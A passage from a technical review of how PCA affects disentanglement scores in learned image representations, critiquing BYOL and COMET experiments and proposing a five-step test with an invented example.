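A β-VAE scored only 0.272 on MCC, but this comparison is weak. Zheng and colleagues did not tune the β-VAE's penalty and trained it on separate images, while LeJEPA learned from pairs of consecutive images.

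In trained encoders, where the representation is only approximately Gaussian, PCA, varimax and FastICA also left the factors almost as mixed as before. Zheng and colleagues tested two image sets with eight factors each, one showing coloured patches of varying intensity and the other showing objects that moved along separate lanes. DSReg raised the MCC from 0.63 to 0.96 on the first set and from 0.59 to 0.96 on the second, about as high as the best rotation found using labels.

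The estimated pixel effects can also be used instead of variance to choose which directions of a representation to keep. When Zheng and colleagues used 16 or 32 axes for eight factors, every direction had variance one, so they could not have used PCA to choose among them. They kept the eight directions with the largest estimated effects on the pixels and then applied DSReg. The MCC stayed within 0.001 of the MCC for the best rotation found with labels.

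DSReg did much worse on dSprites, with an MCC of about 0.60. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, since even a linear readout reached an R² of only about 0.53, which no rotation can improve. The images may also contribute, because a sprite can appear almost anywhere in the frame, so horizontal and vertical position affect nearly the same pixels across the dataset. This comes close to violating the theorem's first condition. The practical algorithm might still separate the two positions, because it compares the sizes of their effects near each image, not just which pixels they affect across the dataset.

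## What did experiments with PCA on BYOL representations show?

The claim that PCA might destroy or enhance disentanglement comes from *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (Cao, Nai and colleagues, 2022). They studied image representations with 1000 axes, learned with the BYOL training method. They used PCA for an informal test of disentanglement and to shorten the representations before computing two of their scores. The test gave good results for two factors of one dataset. But they never computed the same score both before and after PCA, so their results don't show whether PCA helped or harmed disentanglement.

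### BYOL and its three kinds of axes

BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent") trains an encoder without labels. Each training step starts with two randomly altered copies of an image. One network processes the first copy and predicts a second network's output for the other copy. The second network is a slowly updated version of the first. The paper calls BYOL "negative-free" because, unlike many related methods, it does not also push the representations of different images apart.

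BYOL's training does not explicitly favour aligned axes. BYOL also works poorly with few axes. On dSprites, its MED score rose with the number of axes and levelled off at about 512, while the variational autoencoders got worse with more axes. This is a reason to train a long BYOL representation and reduce it afterwards if a short one is needed.

Cao and colleagues measured the mutual information between each axis and each factor and found three kinds of axes. Clean axes had information about one factor, entangled axes had information about several, and uninformative axes had little about any. They also computed top-k MED, keeping the two cleanest axes for each factor, or three on Cars3D and CelebA. The table gives both scores out of 100.

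| Dataset | BYOL, all 1000 axes | BYOL, selected axes | Best variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 31.3 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Shapes3D | 6.0 | 19.7 | 56.1 |
| Cars3D | 9.7 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| SmallNORB | 7.7 | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| CelebA | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Cao and colleagues ran their PCA test only on dSprites, where BYOL did far better than on any other dataset. The scores for selected axes are somewhat inflated, because the axes were selected by the same quantity that MED averages. Still, a rise from 31.3 to 53.7 is good evidence that some of BYOL's axes on dSprites were much more disentangled than the rest.

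The other axes also contained information about the dSprites factors. Logistic regression predicted the factors with an average accuracy of 54.6% from all 1000 axes, compared with 37.9% from the ten selected axes and 34.5% from the β-VAE's ten axes.

### The test with ten components

Cao and colleagues also tried PCA because, unlike selecting clean axes, it doesn't require labels. They reduced BYOL's dSprites representation to ten components and took three images that differed in only one factor. They then computed each component's variance across the three images. A large variance means that the component responds strongly to that factor.

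Changing the horizontal position noticeably varied only one principal component, as did changing the vertical position. Changing the orientation varied both the sixth and ninth components. The researchers concluded that PCA can make the representation more compact while each well-defined factor still changes a single component.

This result is unlikely to be an accident of the choice of axes. If a factor lies along one direction in the ten-dimensional space, we calculate that after a random rotation the most affected component would have only about 38% of the factor's variance on average, with the rest spread over the other nine. So with randomly chosen axes, it would be surprising to see only one component change with each position factor. But Cao and colleagues did not run a random rotation as a control, and the test has other weaknesses.

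This test measures how many components respond to a factor, which is closer to completeness than to disentanglement. A disentangled component must also stay constant when every other factor changes. The published plots cover the two positions and orientation but not scale or shape, so they can't show whether the component for horizontal position also responds to scale. Cao and colleagues did vary scale in a parallel test on the label-selected axes, and only the two expected axes changed.

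The variances also depend on each component's overall size. In the linear model from earlier, changing factor j moves score i in proportion to σᵢWⱼᵢ, so the variance across the three images is proportional to σᵢ²Wⱼᵢ². Suppose two components have overall variances of 10 and 0.1, and each mixes two factors equally. Changing either factor by one standard deviation in each direction gives variances of 5 and 0.05. A bar chart would appear to show only one component moving, although both respond equally strongly relative to their size. Dividing by the overall variances would make both bars 0.5, but the paper does not mention doing this.

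Three images are also too few if the encoding is curved. Suppose one component equals the sine of the orientation and another the cosine. For images at −10, 0 and 10 degrees, the variance of the sine is nearly 400 times that of the cosine, so only one component seems to respond. For images at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the two variances are equal. The label-selected test avoided this problem by using every value of the factor being changed.

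For the same reason, two moving components are not necessarily a failure. If they are a sine and a cosine of the orientation, both depend on orientation alone, so the representation would still be disentangled under our definition. Cao and colleagues attribute the result to the factor itself, because a square looks the same after half a turn. An ellipse does too, but a heart does not, so the visible effect of orientation depends on the shape. In the original representation, axes with information about shape also tended to have information about orientation. The sixth and ninth components may therefore respond to both factors, but varying only the orientation cannot show whether they do.

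We expected PCA to have trouble separating horizontal and vertical position in variational autoencoders because the two probably have nearly equal variances there. BYOL's training randomly mirrors images from left to right but not from top to bottom, which discourages the encoder from distinguishing left from right. This could give the two positions different variances and so allow PCA to separate them. Training BYOL without the mirroring would test this explanation.

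### What clean components imply about the original axes

Cao and colleagues argue that if the reduced representation looks disentangled, the original space "at least captures linearly transformed ground truth factors". This is partly right. Suppose the first component score depends only on the horizontal position p, so that

u₁ᵀ(z − m) = g(p)

for some function g, where u₁ is the first principal direction and m is the average representation. The left-hand side is a weighted sum of BYOL's original axes plus a constant. The original representation therefore encodes g(p) linearly, however many components PCA discarded.

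It need not encode p linearly, because g can be any function. This matters in practice because BYOL is trained to give similar outputs for an image and its mirror image, and mirroring turns p into −p if p is zero at the centre of the image. If the encoder gave both images identical representations, a component could at most encode something like |p|, the distance from the centre line. Moving the sprite sideways would still change only that component, but the component would have an R² of zero for p, because |p| is uncorrelated with p when positions are spread evenly on both sides.

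A real encoder probably keeps some information about left and right, because BYOL applies its training objective after further layers that researchers discard. Fitting a linear readout of position would show whether it does, but the test with three images does not include one.

Finding that each principal component captures a single factor also doesn't show that each original axis did, because PCA can rotate axes that mix factors into alignment with those factors. The PCA test therefore adds little to the evidence from the mutual information and the selected subsets that BYOL's original axes were disentangled.

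Cao and colleagues also say that PCA's influence is usually considered "secondary to the disentanglement learned by a model". They did not test this, and Leemann and colleagues found sharp drops in DCI score after PCA, so the claim is not true in general.

### BYOL's scores after PCA

Cao and colleagues also used PCA in the same paper's benchmark. They reduced BYOL's representations to ten components before computing MIG and SAP on the four synthetic datasets, to match the autoencoders' ten dimensions. They did not do this for MED, DCI, or the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, so no metric was computed for BYOL both with and without PCA.

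The closest substitute is to compare the ten components with the label-selected axes. The table gives MIG out of 100.

| Dataset | BYOL, ten components | BYOL, selected axes | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 29.3 | 3.3 | 26.3 |
| Cars3D | 7.6 | 3.8 | 11.7 |
| SmallNORB | 3.3 | 3.3 | 25.0 |
| Shapes3D | 5.2 | 2.8 | 37.8 |

On dSprites, the components scored almost nine times as high on MIG as the selected axes and slightly higher than the β-VAE. But Cao and colleagues point out that selecting two axes for each factor almost guarantees a low MIG, because both axes have similar amounts of information about the factor. PCA may have raised MIG simply by merging such axes, as in the duplicated layout, rather than by greatly improving the disentanglement.

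We think merging explains much of the difference on dSprites. The selected axes had the highest MED of any representation in the benchmark on this dataset, so mixing alone cannot explain their MIG of 3.3. PCA may also have separated some of the entangled axes, since it used all 1000 axes, not just the selected ten. MIG cannot distinguish merging from separation, but measuring MED or DCI on the ten components would have helped.

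Merging alone should have raised MIG on the other datasets as well, but the good result on dSprites did not carry over. On SmallNORB, MIG was only 3.3 after PCA, even though the selected axes were about as disentangled as the best autoencoder's (MED scores of 25.7 and 25.9, respectively). The many entangled axes may have determined PCA's leading directions. Another possibility is that each factor was spread over several components, which lowers MIG even when no component mixes factors.

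On CelebA, Cao and colleagues used PCA to reduce every method's representation to 40 components. BYOL then had the highest MIG, but its score of 2.6 was still close to zero. Although this procedure treats the methods equally, it may be unfair to variational autoencoders, because their axes tend to have similar variances and PCA may scramble them.

Cao and colleagues also use the Shapes3D score of 5.2 in the comparison mentioned earlier to argue that MIG is biased against long representations. They compare it with a score of 6.7 for an untrained encoder with ten axes, but label the 5.2 "1000-d BYOL", despite the stated reduction to ten components.

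If they did apply PCA, both representations had ten axes, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of length. It would instead suggest that BYOL's leading components on Shapes3D were no better than an untrained encoder's axes by this measure. If they did not apply PCA, the label is correct, but the benchmark's score for Shapes3D did not follow the stated procedure. Either way, the 1.5-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.7 across BYOL's three training runs.

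### PCA within blocks

Some models encode each factor as a vector, or block, instead of a single number. Most disentanglement scores require one number per axis, so researchers must first shorten the blocks. Running PCA separately within each block is much safer than running it on all of BYOL's axes together.

Write the representation as blocks z¹, z² and so on. PCA within block b uses only that block's average mᵇ and principal directions Uᵇ, so the scores are

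yᵇ = (Uᵇ)ᵀ(zᵇ − mᵇ).

No score combines numbers from different blocks. If each block depends on a single factor, so does every score, even when the factors are correlated or have equal variances.

For example, suppose one block is (2p, p) and another is (s, 2s), where position p and size s have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1. PCA on each block separately gives 2.24p and 2.24s. PCA on all four numbers gives 1.58(p + s) and 1.58(p − s), because both blocks have a total variance of 5, so even a small correlation determines the directions.

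PCA within blocks cannot separate factors that share a block, and keeping only one component per block can lose information. If a block encodes hue as a point on a circle, a single component cannot distinguish two hues that mirror each other across its axis.

Three papers are natural places to look for block-by-block PCA, but none reports using it. In *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced COMET, which represents an image as a set of vectors with 64 numbers each. Before scoring this representation, they extracted "D principal components from the set of latents", with D equal to 64. This wording suggests they pooled the vectors and ran PCA once.

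On Falcor3D, a dataset of rendered rooms, COMET had an MIG of 19.6 and an MCC of 76.6, compared with 10.9 and 66.1 for a β-VAE with 64 axes. Du and colleagues applied PCA to COMET and to one other model, but not to the β-VAE. PCA can merge duplicate axes, so it could account for part of COMET's lead in MIG.

Later work also applied PCA before scoring but gave little further detail. *Visual Concepts Tokenization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows COMET in using this step, and represents an image with 20 vectors of 256 numbers each. On Shapes3D, only six of the 20 vectors varied enough to be meaningful. PCA on all 20 vectors together would tend to discard the other 14, while keeping one component from each vector would retain 14 components with almost no information.

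*DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also cites COMET for the PCA step. Its model learns a separate vector for each factor from a pre-trained diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model had an MIG of 56.7 and an MED of 59.5 on Shapes3D. Without scores for the unprocessed vectors or a description of how PCA treated the blocks, we cannot tell what PCA contributed.

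A comparison in *Visual Concepts Tokenization* shows why the processing needs a fuller description. Du and colleagues had reported a BetaVAE score of 99.4 out of 100 for COMET on Falcor3D, but in this comparison COMET did about as well as random guessing on three other datasets. It scored 0.343 on Cars3D, which has three factors (chance is 0.333), 0.166 on Shapes3D, which has six (0.167), and 0.144 on MPI3D, which has seven (0.143). Its MIG was practically zero on all three.

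Mixing by PCA is unlikely to explain the chance-level scores, because the BetaVAE score can stay high when axes mix factors. The scores suggest that almost no usable information about the factors remained. COMET may have failed to learn these datasets, or the processing may have discarded the information. A linear readout from the vectors before PCA would distinguish these explanations.

Blocks can also be shortened without PCA. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) matches the vector for each factor to an entry in a learned list and uses the entry's index as a single number for scoring. Like PCA within blocks, this requires a model that already assigns a separate vector to each factor. BYOL has no such blocks, and finding which of its 1000 axes belong together would require factor labels or other information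 about the factors.

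## How can one test which case holds?

The BYOL experiments did not show what PCA had done to the factors, but a researcher with factor labels can find out using the five steps below. Each factor needs a separate answer, because PCA may give one factor its own component and mix two others.

We apply each step to an invented representation of the disc. Its position p, size s and colour c are independent, evenly spread and have variance 1. The representation has four axes and no noise:

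z₁ = 2p, z₂ = s, z₃ = c, z₄ = 0.5s + 0.5c.

Position, size and colour each have their own axis, and z₄ mixes size and colour. The numbers below are exact values for unlimited data unless we give a sample size.

### Step 1: Split the data

One should fit PCA on one part of the data and compute every score on another. The same applies to anything else that adapts to the data, such as a readout, ICA or axes selected using labels. Similar inputs should go in the same part. When de Varda and colleagues compared language models with brain recordings, they kept whole passages together because neighbouring sentences share content.

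Outliers also need attention, because a few inputs with very large activations could dominate the covariance matrix and determine the leading components. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of every sentence because in most of their models its activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated their results.

### Step 2: Measure what a linear readout recovers

For each factor, one can fit three linear readouts: one from the original axes, one from all the principal component scores, and one from the scores that remain after truncation. One can then compare their R² on held-out inputs.

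All the component scores together must give the same R² as the original axes. If they don't, the comparison is faulty. The software may have dropped components without warning, or the sample may be too small, since n inputs yield at most n − 1 components with any variance. The readout may also use a penalty that depends on the choice of axes, as lasso does. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, gives the same result after any rotation but not after whitening.

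If R² is low even on the original axes, one can try a non-linear predictor such as boosted trees. If it predicts the factor well, the representation encodes the factor non-linearly. For an angle, the readout should predict the sine and cosine, because the angle itself jumps from 360 degrees to 0.

In the invented representation, the component variances are 4, 1.5, 1 and 0. Regressing each factor on the original axes gives an R² of 1, and so does regressing it on all the components. The first two components account for 85% of the variance. With only those two, R² is still 1 for position but falls to 0.5 for size and for colour.

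### Step 3: Estimate the mixing matrix

Regress the axes on the factors. If Z holds the centred representations, one row per input, and V holds the centred factor values, the least-squares estimate of the mixing matrix is

A = ZᵀV(VᵀV)⁻¹.

For uncorrelated factors, the angles between the columns and the contributions ℓⱼ|aⱼ|² now predict what PCA will do.

For the invented representation, the columns are (2, 0, 0, 0) for position, (0, 1, 0, 0.5) for size and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for colour. Position should get its own component because it is perpendicular to the other two factors and contributes a variance of 4, which no other component has. Size and colour each contribute 1.25, and their directions are 78.5 degrees apart. Although these directions are nearly perpendicular, PCA mixes the two factors completely because their contributions are equal. The predicted scores are 2p, 0.87(s + c) and 0.71(s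 − c), up to sign.

One can compare this prediction with the measured correlations between factors and scores. If they differ, something other than the labelled factors has rotated the components, such as uneven noise, an unlabelled factor or a curved encoding. The share of the variance of z that the regression leaves unexplained indicates how large these effects could be.

For curved encodings, Geyer and colleagues offer a substitute for the regression. They train non-linear predictors of a factor on smaller and smaller linear projections of the representation, dropping the least important dimension each time. This gives each factor a subspace, and they score how close to perpendicular the subspaces are. In one synthetic test with ten axes, a random rotation left this score at 0.98 and informativeness at 1.00, while DCI disentanglement fell from 0.99 to 0.21. The score therefore measures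 whether a rotation could separate the factors, but not whether the current axes do.

### Step 4: Compare PCA with other choices of axes

Score the same held-out inputs in seven versions:

- the original axes;
- a selection of the original axes, chosen with labels on the fitting data;
- all the components with non-zero variance;
- the components that remain after truncation;
- many random rotations of the whitened scores;
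- the whitened scores after ICA;
- the whitened scores after the best rotation that labels can find.

One can draw a random rotation by filling a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and making its columns orthonormal. The best supervised rotation has the closed form QPᵀ, where C = PΔQᵀ is the singular value decomposition of C, the matrix of correlations between the whitened scores (rows) and the standardised factors (columns). Zheng and colleagues used this rotation as an upper bound for methods that can only rotate a representation.

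The test should fit one rotation to all the factors at once. Fitting a separate rotation for each factor could hide the fact that the best directions for two factors might not be perpendicular, in which case no single rotation could include both. De Varda and colleagues checked for this by fitting a single rotation to 16 linguistic tasks together, and it fit the tasks about as well as separate rotations did.

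The table gives the results for the invented representation. MCC divides by three in every row, even when only two axes are left.

| Version | Axes | MCC | R²: position | R²: size | R²: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Selected axes (z₁, z₂, z₃) | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full PCA | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated PCA | 2 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random rotations, average | 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
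| PCA, then ICA | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best supervised rotation | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three axes, about 60% of random rotations would score above an MCC of 0.80, because even an arbitrary rotation puts some axis fairly close to each factor. The MCC expected from a random rotation falls as the number of axes grows. Zheng and colleagues approximate it for d axes as √(2 ln d / d), which is about 0.3 for 100 axes. With that many axes, an MCC of 0.80 would be strong evidence of alignment.

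Scores that depend on the number of axes, such as DCI disentanglement, are comparable only between versions of a representation with the same number of axes. For a representation with 1000 axes, that means comparing ten principal components with ten selected axes, and also with the ten original axes of highest variance, which a researcher could pick without labels.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a more practical measure, predicting each factor from a single axis with only a few labelled examples. On their images of coloured patches, their DSReg rotation raised R² from −0.08, which is worse than guessing the average, to 0.88. Predicting from all the axes gave an R² of 0.92 both before and after the rotation.

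### Step 5: Refit PCA on resampled data

One can draw n inputs from the fitting data with replacement, refit PCA and repeat many times. After each refit, one matches each new component to the old one with the largest absolute dot product and records the angle between them. A component that turns by tens of degrees from one resample to the next has no reliable meaning of its own.

*Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) applied this kind of resampling to brain scans. Much of the variability in the second and third components came from the two rotating into each other. In such a case, the plane they span can be stable even though neither component is.

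Resampling can understate the problem because two truly equal variances will still differ slightly in the sample by chance, and every resample inherits that gap. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) restates a related classical result: when variances are tied, the bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for the sample variances, however large the sample. Drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample corrects this. Another simple check is to fit PCA on two separate halves of the data, which do not share the same accidental gap.

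The threshold of Szwagier and Pennec needs no resampling. It treats two neighbouring variances as equal if the gap between them, as a fraction δ of the larger, satisfies

δ/2 < 1 − n^(2/n) + n^(1/n) × √(n^(2/n) − 1).

They recommend interpreting tied components together as one subspace, or rotating them within it by a criterion such as varimax. In 500 small patches from photographs of flowers, the first five components were hard to interpret individually. When grouped into a plane and a three-dimensional subspace, they formed two families of smooth patterns that appeared in every orientation.

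In the invented representation, PCA puts size and colour into two components with variances of 1.5 and 1. The gap is 33%, well above the 21% threshold for 1,000 inputs. We calculate that a sample of that size typically rotates these components by only about 3 degrees, so they are stable, but each is an equal mixture of size and colour. Without z₄, the two variances would be equal and these components would differ from sample to sample.

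### Reading the results

In the decision table, a factor has a good match if some axis correlates strongly with it and only weakly with the other factors. "Chance" means no better than random rotations with the same number of axes.

| Outcome for the factor | R², all components | R², after truncation | Match on original axes | Match after full PCA | Match after best supervised rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
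| Preserved | high | high | good | good | good |
| Destroyed | high | high | good | chance | good |
| Revealed | high | high | poor | good | good |
| Linearly present but still mixed | high | high | poor | chance | good |
| Dropped by truncation | high | low | any | any | good |
| Not linearly encoded | low | low | usually poor | usually poor | poor |

Truncation can occur alongside any other outcome, so the rotation may reveal a factor that is then lost when truncation drops the last component. If a factor is not linearly encoded, correlations can't be used to determine what PCA did to it, and a score based on mutual information, such as MED, is a better measure of the match.

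In the invented representation, PCA preserves position but destroys the separate axes of size and colour. The next table shows how the outcome varies when the axes for size and colour change. In it, z₁ is still 2p, z₄ is gone, and each pair of numbers refers to size first and colour second.

| z₂ | z₃ | Best correlation, original axes | Best correlation, full PCA | R², two components | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
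| 1.5s | c | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | preserved, but truncation drops colour |
| 0.71(1.5s − c) | 0.71(1.5s + c) | 0.83, 0.55 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | revealed, but truncation drops colour |
| s + c | 0.5(s − c) | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 | still mixed |

PCA changes nothing in the last row because s + c and s − c are already uncorrelated. So the fact that PCA leaves the axes unchanged is not evidence that they were disentangled.

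### When the factors are correlated

In natural data, some combinations of factor values are usually more common than others. If larger discs tend to be redder, for example, one should fit PCA on data with that correlation, because it affects which directions PCA finds in actual use. Fitting PCA on balanced data, in which the factors are independent, could hide a harmful rotation.

Scoring requires balanced data, in which the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose truncation has removed colour completely, and colour has a correlation of 0.6 with size. On natural data, a readout can still predict colour from size, with an R² of 0.36. A new readout fitted to balanced data has an R² of 0, which correctly reflects the loss of colour.

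Correlation also distorts alignment scores. It can inflate MCC, as we saw earlier, and it lowers scores based on mutual information. If size and colour are correlated, for example, an axis that responds only to size also carries information about colour. The checklist in *Who Guards the Guardians?* recommends R² for correlated factors, but R² cannot detect mixing, so balanced data are a better solution when available.

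One can easily balance a synthetic dataset by drawing every combination of factor values equally often. With natural data, one can discard or reweight inputs until the factors are uncorrelated, as long as the rare combinations occur at all. The balanced data must then be split into one part for fitting the readouts and the supervised rotation and another for scoring. Zheng and colleagues used a similar design, fitting their rotation on data with correlated or rare factor values and scoring it on balanced held-out data, where it still improved the match with individual factors.

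If balancing is impossible, changing the correlation between attributes may be enough. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) proposes to measure disentanglement by how accurate predictions remain after such a change. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the predictor for one factor was relying on another.

An encoder trained on correlated data may mix the factors before PCA is applied. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained variational autoencoders on versions of standard datasets in which two factors usually rose together. One version correlated object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D. Of the 180 models trained with this strong correlation, even the one with the best DCI score did not separate size from angle. One of its axes followed the line along which the two rose together,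 and another was roughly perpendicular to that line.

Träuble and colleagues also prove that training favours such a result. A variational autoencoder assumes that its axes are independent. If size and angle each had an axis, the model would generate combinations that the data seldom contain, so it can fit the data perfectly only if its axes mix size and angle. A researcher who doesn't score the original axes might blame PCA for this mixing.

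### PCA with one factor held fixed

With labels, one can also use PCA itself to find the direction of each factor. Saha and colleagues (2025), whose method we discussed in connection with ties, take the direction u in which the representation varies least among inputs that share one value of the factor. Because the sign of u is arbitrary, they combine the results for several fixed values by averaging the matrices uuᵀ and taking the leading eigenvector of the average. They then project the representation onto the directions found for all the factors.

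In the linear model, this can succeed where ordinary PCA fails because it doesn't require the columns to be perpendicular to one another or the contributions to differ. When factor j is fixed and the others are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is the sum of ℓₖaₖaₖᵀ over the other factors k. A direction with zero variance must be perpendicular to all of their columns, so the score along it depends only on factor j.

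For the invented representation, we must first discard the component with zero variance, because it would tie with the direction we want. In the remaining three dimensions, fixing size gives a direction whose score is 1.10s and fixing colour gives one whose score is 1.10c, so the method separates the two factors that ordinary PCA mixed.

These two directions are 78.5 degrees apart, ignoring signs. The separation here is perfect, although Saha and colleagues treat departures from a right angle as a sign of entanglement. A small angle matters in practice mainly because it increases the effect of noise on the scores.

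On Shapes3D, the gains were largest for AVAE, an autoencoder whose training does not favour any particular axes. Its MIG rose from 0.08 on the original axes to 0.67 on the new directions, and its FactorVAE score rose from 73 to 92. The new directions were almost perpendicular, which suggests that AVAE had separated the factors but not aligned them with its axes.

The method needs many inputs that share one factor value while the other factors vary, so a labelled test set alone is not enough. It therefore cannot replace PCA where the factors are unknown. It can show that directions that separate the factors exist, much as the best supervised rotation does, but not that PCA on ordinary data would find them.

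### Testing without labels

Without labels, large gaps between the component variances show that the data determine PCA's directions, and stability across resamples shows this more directly. Neither test can show that the directions match factors, because a stable direction can still mix factors, as with the mixtures of size and colour.

If ICA finds axes along which the data are much less Gaussian than along the principal components, and the factors are plausibly independent, PCA has probably left some factors mixed. In the invented representation, the component for position has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, while the two mixed components have −0.6 until ICA rotates them.

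One can also train the same model several times and compare the results. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* introduced UDR, a score that ranks models by how closely their axes agree across training runs. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains that UDR assumes disentangled representations are similar across runs, up to the order and sign of the axes, while entangled ones differ. A model's score is its median similarity to the other models, usually in a set of 5 to 50.

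UDR has worked well on the axes that models learn. In the paper that introduced it, UDR was tested on 5,400 variational autoencoders and often ranked them more accurately than scores that use labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) compared pairs of models from five training runs and found that UDR typically rose and fell with MCC.

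After PCA, however, the assumption that entangled representations differ between training runs fails, because rotated copies of a representation have the same component scores. If two runs produced rotated copies of the invented representation, they would agree perfectly on s + c and s − c. UDR should therefore compare the models' original axes, not their component scores.

Such rotated copies are to be expected under certain conditions, because Nelson and colleagues prove that separately trained autoencoders and classifiers then learn nearly the same representation up to a rotation. They call agreement between runs *statistical identifiability* and agreement with the true factors *structural identifiability*. The second requires further assumptions about how the factors produce the data, so a method that makes separately trained models agree may not have found the factors.

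When labels are unavailable, the closest substitute for a labelled test is to change the inputs in controlled ways. A researcher can shift, enlarge or recolour an image without knowing its factor values. The researcher makes one change at a time to many images and divides the resulting change in each component score by that component's standard deviation. In a disentangled representation, each component responds to only one kind of change. In the invented representation, enlarging the disc by one standard deviation moves both mixed components by 0.71 standard deviations, and changing its colour by one standard deviation does the same, which shows that each component mixes size and colour.

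This test covers only the factors that a researcher knows how to change. An edited photograph may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the encoder's response may reveal little about ordinary inputs. Finally, a component may fail to respond because of how the encoder was trained. BYOL, for example, learns to ignore some of the changes that a researcher would want to try.
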